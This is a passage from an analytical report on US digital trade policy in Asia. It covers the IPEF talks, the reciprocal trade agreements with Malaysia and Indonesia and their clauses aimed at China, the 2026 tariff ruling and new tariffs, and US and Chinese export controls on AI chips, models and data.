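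A treaty rule normally also binds the country that proposed it, so if the United States asks Indonesia to give up the power to require local servers, Indonesia can ask whether the United States will do the same. In 2023, Tai in effect answered that her country was not ready to decide. Her reason applied at least as well to Indonesia, which also has to regulate large American technology companies and has less influence over them than Congress does.

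A powerful country can sometimes get others to accept rules it does not follow by offering access to its market or threatening to take that access away, as the United States has done with tariffs since 2025. IPEF did neither, so the American offer on data depended heavily on reciprocity. Once the United States would no longer commit to binding data rules itself, it had little else to offer other countries in return for accepting them.

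The rival explanation is that IPEF failed because it offered no market access. This lack of access mattered to some partners. The Jakarta Post's *Ministers fail to reach consensus on IPEF, need more talks on trade* (2023) reported that experts saw the failure as a setback for Indonesia's hope of exporting more to the United States, including critical minerals. US precedent also supports this explanation, since the earlier US agreements in Asia with strong digital rules all came with tariff cuts, and even the 2019 digital agreement with Japan was accompanied by a small tariff deal.

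However, seven of the 12 countries negotiating with the United States in the trade pillar belonged to the CPTPP and were already bound to allow free data flows among themselves. Extending this to the United States would have been a small concession. South Korea was about to accept similar rules by joining DEPA, even though DEPA cuts no tariffs. The rules would have been newest to the other four countries, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Fiji, and their governments were the most likely to want something in return.

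The success of the other three pillars shows that countries would sign an agreement with the United States without tariff cuts. It is weaker evidence that they would accept binding limits on their power over data, which is a bigger request. The three agreements mostly involved cooperation, and some brought the prospect of money.

The digital talks stopped because the United States suspended them, before any Asian government had publicly refused its terms. Offering tariff cuts would not have produced data rules once Washington had withdrawn its proposals for them. Had it kept those proposals, it could probably have reached an agreement with about eight countries even without tariff cuts, though perhaps with long delays for Vietnam. The digital talks therefore failed because the United States was unwilling to be bound, while the lack of market access would have limited how many countries joined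 a successful agreement.

The trade pillar as a whole failed for other reasons. Tai said negotiators were near consensus on only about half of its roughly ten subjects. Labour was another sticking point, and Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat facing re-election, opposed the pillar because it lacked enforceable labour standards. Even if negotiators had agreed on a data text, it might have had to wait for agreement on the other subjects.

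The lack of market access may also have weakened support in the United States. Tariff cuts abroad would have given American farmers and manufacturers a reason to defend the trade pillar in Congress. Without those cuts, technology companies were among the most obvious winners, which made it easier for Warren and her allies to portray the digital rules as a gift to Big Tech.

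## The US reciprocal trade agreements and their clauses on third countries

The Biden administration had asked Asian governments for digital commitments without offering them lower tariffs. The second Trump administration raised tariffs, then offered to reduce them for governments that signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. Executive Order 14257 announced the "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025. They covered most of the world and included rates of 24% on Malaysian goods and 32% on Indonesian goods. Malaysia signed an agreement on 26 October 2025 and Indonesia on 19 February 2026, each with a 19% tariff on most goods. The United States also promised Indonesia a 0% rate on some listed products, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

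The digital obligations fall almost entirely on the United States' partners. Of the five digital articles in the Malaysian agreement, only the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions also binds the United States. None of the digital articles in the Indonesian agreement binds it. The United States could therefore demand commitments on data that it had declined to make itself in 2023.

Both agreements also contain third-country clauses, which limit or penalise a party's agreements or dealings with countries outside the treaty. The main texts do not name China, but it is the obvious target of several clauses.

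### Data "across trusted borders"

Article 3.2 obliges Malaysia to let businesses transfer data "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections". According to CCIA, eight of the ten American agreements use the phrase "trusted borders". The main texts of the agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia do not define it or specify who decides which borders qualify.

The United States must count as trusted, because the article is about digital trade with it. Indonesia's annex makes this explicit by requiring Indonesia to recognise the United States as having adequate data protection under Indonesian law. The article does not settle whether other countries count as trusted. If a shop in Jakarta rents its software from an American company, Indonesia has to let the shop's customer records go to California, but it is unclear whether they may go to the company's data centre in Singapore.

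The reference to "trusted" borders in article 3.2 probably limits what American companies can demand, but it does not stop Malaysia or Indonesia from letting data go to China. The CPTPP's free-flow clause covers transfers to any country, whereas an American company that relied on article 3.2 to send records to Shanghai would have to argue that the Chinese border is "trusted". Washington would be unlikely to support that argument.

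The article also lacks the CPTPP's tests for a justified restriction. Malaysia and the United States could disagree about whether a privacy rule is an "appropriate protection", and no tribunal could decide. Indonesia's annex is more precise. It bars rules that data must be processed in the country, particularly in finance, as long as regulators have the same full access to data abroad that the US–Japan agreement requires. American insurers may store data abroad without that condition.

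In the other Asian agreements, Cambodia and Taiwan promise "free transfer" across trusted borders. Bangladesh must accept Global CBPR certificates as a lawful basis for sending personal data abroad, according to CCIA. This gives the privacy scheme legal force in a country outside the Global CBPR Forum.

Some digital commitments favour American companies over Chinese ones more directly. Malaysia's annex, as CCIA quotes it, exempts American social media and cloud companies from paying 6% of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund. Malaysia could still collect this payment from TikTok or Alibaba Cloud.

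### Speaking to Washington before signing

Article 3.3 is the clause most directly concerned with who writes Asia's digital rules. It requires Malaysia to "consult with the United States", and Indonesia to "communicate" with it, before entering into a new digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardizes essential ...".

Consulting normally means giving the other side a real chance to respond and considering what it says, whereas Indonesia could probably communicate by sending a letter. Neither version sets a deadline, requires the government to show the United States a draft, or makes US consent a condition of signing.

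Article 2.3 contains an outright ban, stating that Malaysia "shall not enter into agreements or understandings with third countries" that contain certain food standards incompatible with American or international ones. Article 3.3 has no such wording, which is good evidence that it leaves the final decision to Malaysia.

Article 3.3 is somewhat ambiguous about when it applies, because "that jeopardizes" could describe either the agreement or the country. On the first reading, a harmless digital agreement with China would not require consultation with the United States, while on the second, any digital agreement with China might. The first reading is more natural, since the article is about agreements, but the United States could argue for the second.

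### Matching American trade restrictions

Article 5.1 goes further because it can require a partner to act against another country's goods or services. It applies when the United States restricts an import from a third country and "considers" the restriction relevant to its economic or national security. Once notified, Malaysia must adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable that both governments accept.

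The duty applies only if the measure addresses "a shared economic or national security concern". Indonesia's version adds that the concern must be "identified by the Parties", so Indonesia can argue that it has no duty until both governments agree that they share a concern. Malaysia can make a similar argument, but the text of its agreement supports it less clearly.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department barred imports of connected cars with certain Chinese software, starting with model year 2027. If the United States notified Malaysia of that ban under article 5.1 and Malaysia adopted an equivalent measure, Malaysia could hurt its own car industry, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns nearly half of Proton, the best-known Malaysian brand. Malaysia could deny that it shared the US concern, or accept the concern and propose a timetable of many years. The article also covers services,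 so the United States could use it to seek Malaysian restrictions on a Chinese cloud service that it had barred at home.

Indonesia's government has played down the clause. Responding to Chinese concern about the agreement, Fithra Faisal Hastiadi, an adviser at the government's communications agency, said that article 5.1 remains subject to national interests and that Indonesia would not automatically follow American policy, according to VOI's *Bakom Emphasizes that the RI-US ART is Subject to National Interests*. However, the words "in accordance with its national interest" appear only in the article's second paragraph, which deals with unfair practices by companies that third countries own or control. Indonesia's better defence against the duty to match American restrictions is that both governments have to identify the concern.

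Article 5.2 adds commitments to align with American export controls.

### Ending the agreement over a rival deal

Article 5.3 sets out the explicit penalty in the same words for Malaysia and Indonesia. If either country enters into a new "bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement" that jeopardises essential US interests, the United States may ask for consultations. If those fail, it may terminate its reciprocal trade agreement with that country and reimpose the tariff rate in Executive Order 14257.

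The article adds little to the existing right to leave, because either side can already end the Malaysian agreement for any reason on 180 days' notice, and the Indonesian one on 30 days' notice. It matters mainly because it specifies in advance which conduct by the partner might lead the United States to end the agreement and what tariff would follow.

The United States had tried a similar idea in the USMCA. Article 32.10 covers free trade agreements between a member and a "non-market country". This means a country that any of the three members treated as a non-market economy under its own trade remedy law when they signed the USMCA, and with which none of them had a free trade agreement. China fits this definition. A member must give the others three months' notice before negotiating with such a country and let them review the full text at least 30 days before signing. If it goes ahead,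 the others may end the USMCA on six months' notice and replace it with an agreement between themselves.

| Clause | Rival agreements it covers | Duty beforehand | Specific penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMCA, 32.10 | Free trade agreements with a non-market country | Notice before talks and a chance to read the text | The other members may end the USMCA |
| Malaysia, 3.3 | New digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | Consult | None |
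| Indonesia, 3.3 | Same as Malaysia | Communicate | None |
| Malaysia and Indonesia, 5.3 | New bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreements that jeopardise those interests | None | Termination and the old tariff, if consultations fail |
| Jordan, 3.2 | New digital trade agreements that jeopardise essential US interests | None | Termination |

The USMCA clause, Article 32.10, sets stricter procedures but is more predictable. Canada can tell whether China is a non-market country, whereas Malaysia has to guess what the United States regards as an essential interest. Article 32.10 also binds the United States, which would have to give Canada and Mexico the same notice before negotiating a free trade agreement with China. Articles 3.3 and 5.3 place no such duty on the United States.

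American negotiators were more specific in two other agreements. Bangladesh's termination clause refers to a non-market country, as the USMCA's does. Jordan's clause, which CCIA reproduces, lets the United States terminate over a digital trade agreement alone and does not mention consultations.

A dispute in January 2026 showed a limit of the USMCA model. Canada agreed to lower tariffs on a set number of Chinese electric cars in return for relief for its farm exports. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China, and Prime Minister Mark Carney answered that Canada was not seeking a free trade agreement with China. Such a narrow deal probably does not trigger article 32.10, but Trump still threatened Canada with a penalty much larger than any in the treaty.

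### Indonesia's promise on network equipment

Article 5.2 of Indonesia's annex comes closer to keeping Chinese technology out than any clause on data flows. Indonesia "shall use only communication technology suppliers" that do not compromise the security or intellectual property of its networks, including 5G, 6G, satellites and undersea cables. It must also consult the United States on which suppliers fail to meet that standard.

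The annex does not name Huawei, but American officials have made the same accusations against the company for years. Priyandita and Lebang (2026) point out in *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* that Washington gets no formal veto, but they argue that the consultations will still let American threat assessments influence what Indonesia buys. They also expect these provisions to outlast the tariffs, since a telecoms network built around one supplier's equipment is expensive to change.

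The annex also requires Indonesia's ports and commercial fleet to use logistics platforms that protect data from "other foreign governments". This looks like a response to LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed cargo-tracking platform that American officials regard as a source of intelligence. The annex exempts foreign ships that lay telecoms cables from rules reserving domestic shipping for Indonesian vessels, unless they are associated with a "country of concern".

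How much Chinese business this provision excludes depends on how Indonesia applies it. The government could decide after consultation that Huawei meets the standard, perhaps with extra testing. It could also argue that "Indonesia shall use" refers to public networks and not to every private operator's purchases. The shop in Jakarta could still rent ordinary business software from Alibaba, because the annex concerns communications infrastructure.

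### Malaysia negotiates a digital agreement with China

Suppose that the American agreement is already in force, which would make all the clauses above binding, and that Malaysia and China negotiate a bilateral digital agreement. Their agreement repeats RCEP's free-flow clause and self-judging exceptions, recognises each country's electronic trade documents and promises cooperation on AI, but cuts no tariffs.

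Malaysia has to make the initial decision about whether the relevant clause, Article 3.3, applies. It could argue that the text jeopardises nothing because RCEP already contains the same data rules. The United States might object that linking Malaysian and Chinese systems more closely would bring more Malaysian data under Chinese jurisdiction, including records about American customers and companies.

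The US agreement with Malaysia does not specify who decides whether "essential U.S. interests" are at risk. Article 5.1 applies when the United States "considers" a restriction relevant to its security, but articles 3.3 and 5.3 have no such wording. A tribunal might therefore have required proof of the risk, but the agreement does not provide for one. The United States can act on its own view, and Malaysia can only dispute it politically.

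Malaysia's safest course would be to consult American officials by describing the draft, listening to their objections and perhaps changing a few provisions. It could then sign without breaching article 3.3, even if Washington still opposed the deal.

If Malaysia signed without consulting, the United States could call this a breach and respond under its own law, although article 7.4 requires it to seek consultations first "when practicable". The most likely response would be a new tariff, if American law allowed one.

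Article 5.3 might also apply, depending on what "preferential economic agreement" means. Malaysia could argue that a text without tariff cuts gives China no preference. The United States could reply that any right reserved for Chinese companies is preferential. Malaysia has the better argument, because article 3.3 covers digital agreements separately and gives no right to terminate over them, whereas the Jordanian text gives one. If the deal with China also lowered duties on Chinese servers or guaranteed Chinese cloud companies access to a closed sector, the case for applying article 5.3 would be much stronger.

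Article 2.7 gives the United States the benefit of any commitment on trade in services that Malaysia "has made or hereafter makes" in a trade agreement with another country. If Malaysia opened its market to Chinese cloud companies in such an agreement, American ones could claim the same terms. The article may already give the United States some of what Malaysia promised CPTPP members, although the two governments could disagree about whether the CPTPP's data rules are commitments on services.

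Negotiating through ASEAN would give Malaysia more flexibility. Malaysia signed the upgraded China–ASEAN agreement, including its digital chapter, two days after its agreement with the United States. It could argue that article 5.3 covers only bilateral deals and that an upgrade is not a "new" agreement. But ASEAN agreements may not be exempt from article 3.3, because it lacks the express exception for commitments to ASEAN found in article 2.7.

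### Consultation and sovereignty

Malaysian critics object that the agreement gives the United States a say in Malaysia's treaties and trade policy. The Malaysian government replies that it has to consult the United States but does not need its approval, so Malaysia still decides which agreements to sign.

The government is right about the law on article 3.3, but its reply is weaker as a description of what would happen in practice. Consultation would give Washington warning of a deal while it could still press for changes. Malaysian officials would know that the United States could raise tariffs on their country's exports, so they might drop a provision, or never propose it, without any American official forbidding it.

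The reply also fits the other clauses less well. Article 5.1 requires Malaysia to adopt measures, not just discuss them, although Malaysia can dispute that a concern is shared. Article 5.3 leaves Malaysia free to sign a deal with China but penalizes it for doing so.

A defender could add that every trade agreement limits what a government may do, and that Malaysia can leave this one on 180 days' notice. The CPTPP restricts Malaysia's data laws more tightly than article 3.2 does. But the CPTPP's other members accept the same limits, whereas the United States does not have to consult Malaysia about its own digital agreements. The United States can also impose new tariffs under article 7.4 even if Malaysia complies fully. The critics therefore have a stronger case that the bargain is unequal than that it gives Washington a veto.

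### The Supreme Court ruling and the new tariffs

Executive Order 14257 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president regulate transactions with foreign countries in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed its agreement, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs.

Trump turned to other laws, imposing a temporary global tariff under a provision that allows one for up to 150 days without a vote in Congress. When this 10% tariff expired on 24 July, the United States introduced tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labour, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Malaysia's rate is 10%, but this lower rate depends on labour reforms it has promised, according to Yusof's *Why Malaysia's 10%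 US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026).

The legal basis for the forced-labour tariffs is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR act against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 25 November, USTR (2026) made such findings about excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. The proposed tariffs are capped at 18% for Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia, Thailand and Bangladesh and 15% for Taiwan, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account, so the new rates would not simply be added to them. The new tariffs cannot take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026).

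### Which agreements are in force

Malaysia had not ratified its agreement by July 2026 and is not known to have done so since. A group of Malaysian MPs has challenged the agreement in court, with no known judgment so far. In March a Malaysian minister called the deal "null and void", according to a headline cited in M&T Advisory's *Between Strategic Opportunities and Economic Anxiety in the U.S. Indonesia Trade Deal*. This was an overstatement, because the US Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to impose tariffs, not on the validity of agreements with other governments.

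By July the government was more cautious. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said it would assess the agreement and involve MPs before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm that they have finished their legal procedures. Until it takes effect, Malaysia does not have to consult anyone under article 3.3.

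Delaying ratification has not visibly hurt Malaysia so far. Its trade with the United States rose 10.1% in the first four months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). This figure is weak evidence of what ratification would have changed, since the tariff ruling lowered the rate during the same period.

Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the two governments exchange the same kind of notices. In February the White House expected them to begin their domestic procedures within weeks, but they are not known to have finished.

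Thailand is at an earlier stage. On 17 November 2026 Trump and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul issued a joint statement on a trade agreement (the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026)). It declares the negotiations substantially concluded but lists no tariff rates, products or starting date, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026). Trump said the formal agreement would be ready in the coming weeks, while a Thai spokesperson said lawyers still had to review the details (Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026)). Until the governments publish the text, outsiders cannot tell whether Thailand has accepted clauses like articles 3.3 and 5.3.

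The Thai talks also show how widely Washington has used tariff pressure. Lohatepanont (2026) writes in *Thailand and America Step Closer to a Trade Agreement* that the US tariff rate on Thai goods fell from 36% to 19% during the 2025 negotiations, and that Trump at one point made a trade deal conditional on an end to the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia.

### What the threat in article 5.3 is worth now

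Even before the ruling, the threat was much smaller for some countries than for others. Bangladesh's agreement lets the United States restore the old tariff rate for any unresolved breach, so the same comparison applies to Bangladesh.

| Country | Rate in the April 2025 order | Rate in its agreement | Ceiling proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 19% | 18% |
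| Bangladesh | 37% | 19% | 18% |

A return to the old rate would have raised the tariff on most Malaysian goods by five percentage points and ended the exemptions for listed products. Indonesia's tariff would have risen by 13 points.

The United States can no longer carry out the threat as written, because the order's tariffs have no legal basis. Only Congress can give the president the power to impose them, so Malaysia's consent in a trade agreement does not provide that basis, and Congress has not approved these agreements. Washington could still terminate the Malaysian agreement, but that would also free Malaysia from its commitments on data, source code and consultation.

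The United States could also try to reach the same 24% through Section 301, which sets no maximum rate but requires USTR to investigate a foreign practice and connect the tariff to it. The investigation into manufacturing capacity opened on 11 March 2026, and its tariffs cannot begin before late January 2027. A digital agreement with China has no obvious connection to excess factory capacity, so raising that tariff in response to such an agreement would probably lead to a lawsuit. The lawsuit might fail, because American courts have given USTR a good deal of freedom. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld USTR's decision to extend Section 301 tariffs to many more Chinese goods after China retaliated against the original ones.

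The November proposals better indicate what an agreement is worth now. Newsroom America reports that concluding a reciprocal trade agreement would lower the tariff ceiling from 35% to 20% for Vietnam, from 25% to 17% for India and from 20% to 10% for Singapore. If Malaysia lost its agreement and USTR treated it the same way, its tariff could rise by well over the five points in article 5.3. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reports that Malaysia is still negotiating to keep its total tariff at or below 19%, which suggests it takes the risk seriously.

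However, USTR has not said that Malaysia's ceiling depends on ratification. Thailand has the same 18% ceiling with only a joint statement, and Malaysia has not ratified its agreement. For now, Malaysia seems to get much the same tariff treatment without being bound by the third-country clauses, which gives it a good reason to delay ratification.

A Malaysian government considering a digital agreement with China would therefore worry less about article 5.3 than about what USTR might do with the tariffs it is now preparing. The tariff threat is slower and harder to predict than the one in article 5.3. It exists whether or not Malaysia ratifies the US agreement, and it applies equally to countries that never signed a third-country clause.

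## Where open data rules and export controls collide

The United States can put pressure on its partners in Asia through export controls as well as tariffs. Export controls are legal restrictions on sending listed goods, software or technology to particular countries, users or uses. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US Commerce Department uses these controls to decide which foreigners may buy them. Since 2022 Washington has tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from training the strongest AI models. For part of that time, it was also asking Asian governments to let data move freely.

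Open data rules and export controls mostly cover different things. A free-flow clause would let a Malaysian hospital group send its scans to a data centre in Singapore, while an export control determines whether that data centre can get the chips to train a model on them. The Commerce Department can refuse the chips without violating the free-flow clause, but the hospital group gains little from being allowed to send its scans if the data centre cannot process them.

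Open data rules and export controls overlap when the controlled item is information. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company that sends one from California to Tokyo is transferring data across a border. If the United States required a licence for that transfer, it would be restricting something its agreement with Japan protects and would have to rely on an exception.

### The AI diffusion rule

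The Biden administration came close to creating this conflict in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule tightened the licensing of advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

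The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Every other country had a general quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with more available to companies that Washington approved.

This ranking differed from the one implied by American trade policy. Of the United States' 13 partners in IPEF, only Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea were in the top group. Singapore, a free trade partner since 2004 that had signed more digital agreements than almost any other country, was in the middle group with countries that had signed none.

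On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry and allies. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish one.

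### Exporting American AI

Meanwhile, the administration tried to increase sales. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Under the order, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government then helps the groups it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

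The programme depends on open data rules. If Indonesia's health ministry bought a package that ran partly on servers in Singapore, Indonesian law would have to let the records go there. A free-flow clause would help if the customer were a private hospital, but not the ministry, because these clauses exclude data that governments hold. Each package also has to comply with export controls, which the order did not relax.

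### The chip rules of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals and replaces the diffusion rule, and creates two licence requirements that matter for Southeast Asia.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because the US Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning the chips could reach users the US government wants to exclude. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if certain reports are made.

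The other depends on the customer and applies in every country. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same rating, so a Chinese company can still rent just over a third as many without triggering this requirement.

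The Bureau needed the second requirement because of its own earlier advice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent time on one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

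The destination requirement fits badly with the idea of trusted partners. Singapore is a founding member of the Global CBPR Forum, so Washington trusts Singapore's privacy system enough to share a certificate with it, yet considers the country a high-risk place to send chips. The exemption also covers only American companies. A Japanese company needs a licence to put chips in a Malaysian data centre, even though Japan has accepted stricter data commitments to the United States than any other Asian country. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other data centre operators in Thailand.

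The Bureau has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It says it will watch for them and lists possible responses, including import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls.

### Chip sales to China under the truce

While Washington was tightening the rules for Southeast Asia, it relaxed some controls on China. Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended for one year a rule that had extended its export blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China suspended new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

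In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to export certain chips with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the volume of a chip sold to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China still could not buy the most advanced chips in October 2026.

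The truce has barely survived. After Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Analysts quoted in The Star's *No happy ending yet* (2026) still called the truce fragile, and Washington had offered only a short extension. Nor did the truce prevent the November rule. 박's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department released the rule shortly before another meeting between Trump and Xi.

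Under these changes, the Bureau will review applications case by case, whether an exporter wants to send H200s to a company in Shanghai or serve the same company from Malaysia. Washington may have closed the indirect route because direct sales give it a record of the buyer and a share of the money, while rentals gave it neither. But a Malaysian hospital group that buys its own H200s now needs a licence too, which is harder to explain if the same chips can go to China.

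### What article 5.2 asks of Malaysia and Indonesia

In the reciprocal trade agreements, partners agree to help with these controls. Under article 5.2 of its agreement, Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force" in the United States, meaning those that Washington adopts without agreeing them with other exporting countries. It must also keep Malaysian companies from weakening those controls or backfilling, which means selling a customer what American companies may no longer sell it.

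The corresponding duty for Indonesia is to "align with U.S. export controls". Because this wording omits "all unilateral", Indonesia could argue that it may choose which controls to follow, or that the duty covers only controls adopted through the multilateral groups mentioned in the same sentence. Neither argument is very strong, because the ordinary meaning of "U.S. export controls" includes unilateral ones.

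| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with US export controls |
| Companies on American blacklists | Cooperate with a view to restricting dealings with them | Same |
| Security screening of foreign investment | Explore setting up a mechanism | Set up a mechanism and use it |
| What the United States offers | It may take cooperation into account | Same |

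Indonesia's terms are therefore softer on export controls but firmer on investment. Both countries would act through their own regulatory processes, which would give them some control over how and when they comply.

A dispute over the Malaysian text would probably be about whether "in force" means the controls that existed when Malaysia signed in October 2025 or those that exist at any given time. Under the first reading, Malaysia has no duty to align with the rule of November 2026. Article 2.12 supports that reading because it expressly mentions border measures that the United States "may adopt in the future", while article 5.2 has no such words.

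Under the first reading, the list of controls was fixed when Malaysia signed on 26 October 2025. The blacklist rule on half-owned companies was in force that day, but four days later the United States agreed with China to suspend it. Malaysia would therefore have to align with a rule that the United States had stopped applying. The second reading avoids this problem and is probably what American negotiators meant, but it would let the United States change Malaysia's obligations without asking, including when it relaxes or tightens controls as part of its bargaining with China.

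In return, the United States offers both countries very little. If it determines that a partner is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls and investment reviews, but it does not promise chips or faster licences. It also says it will work with each country to streamline defence trade.

Under the November rule, Malaysia and Indonesia, which have signed agreements, need the same licences as Singapore, which has not. This is early evidence that the offer may bring little benefit. Neither agreement is in force yet, and cooperation might still count when the Bureau reviews individual applications, but that possibility would give a company's bank little assurance.

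### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States has also begun to control exports of data. A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 limits access to Americans' sensitive data by six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule applies when one or more transactions within 12 months involve more than a set amount of data.

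| Kind of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as large-scale data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

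Above these thresholds, American companies may not sell data to Chinese buyers or give them access to human genomes. They may hire a Chinese cloud company, employ staff in China or accept certain Chinese investments only if they follow government security requirements. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or has had names removed, and it covers some data linked to the US government in any amount. Exemptions include ordinary financial services and some routine transfers within a corporate group.

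The rule also covers companies in other countries if Chinese owners hold at least half of them. The Justice Department calls these companies "covered persons", the same term that trade agreements use for the businesses whose data transfers they protect. A Chinese-owned company in Canada could be subject to the rule and also have its data transfers protected by a trade agreement.

Suppose a Canadian company offers online medical appointments in the United States and wants a laboratory in Shanghai to analyse the records of 20,000 American patients. The USMCA forbids the United States to restrict data transfers for the company's business, even to a country outside the agreement. The Justice Department's rule restricts this transfer by allowing it only under the security requirements.

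The United States could invoke the USMCA's public policy exception, but it would have to show that the restriction was necessary. The self-judging security exception would be much safer. The agreement with Japan has a similar exception and no tribunal. The rule is therefore probably compatible with both agreements, but only because American negotiators kept the same freedom that China would need to defend its own data laws under the CPTPP.

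The American rule targets six countries and does not generally require companies to store data in the United States, while China restricts transfers to every country and makes some companies keep data at home. China's category of "important data" is much vaguer than anything in the American table. But the two governments set similar thresholds for health records, with China's security assessments and the American restrictions both starting at about 10,000 people.

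The American rule also affects data sent to Asian partners. An American company can sell location records to a data broker in Singapore only if the broker promises not to pass them on to China. This condition is a more precise version of the "trusted borders" in the reciprocal trade agreements, and it does more to keep data from China than any free-flow clause.

### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of controlled exports. Of the 40, it would ban 14 from export and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

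The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan reports that China could restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

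The draft distinguishes between exporting a model and selling access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would not be covered. Open-source exports and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get simplified licences.

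Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it was published. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. This suggests that Beijing wants to supervise the spread of Chinese models more than to stop it.

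China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Wendy Cutler, a former American negotiator, saw it as a sign that the truce was fragile and warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions, China Money Network reports.

A ban on sending model weights abroad restricts data flows, so it could conflict with China's commitments in RCEP. If a Malaysian data centre's business depended on receiving a Chinese model, Malaysia could object that China was preventing the transfer. But China could invoke RCEP's security exception, which other members are not allowed to dispute.

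### A Chinese company rents computers in Johor

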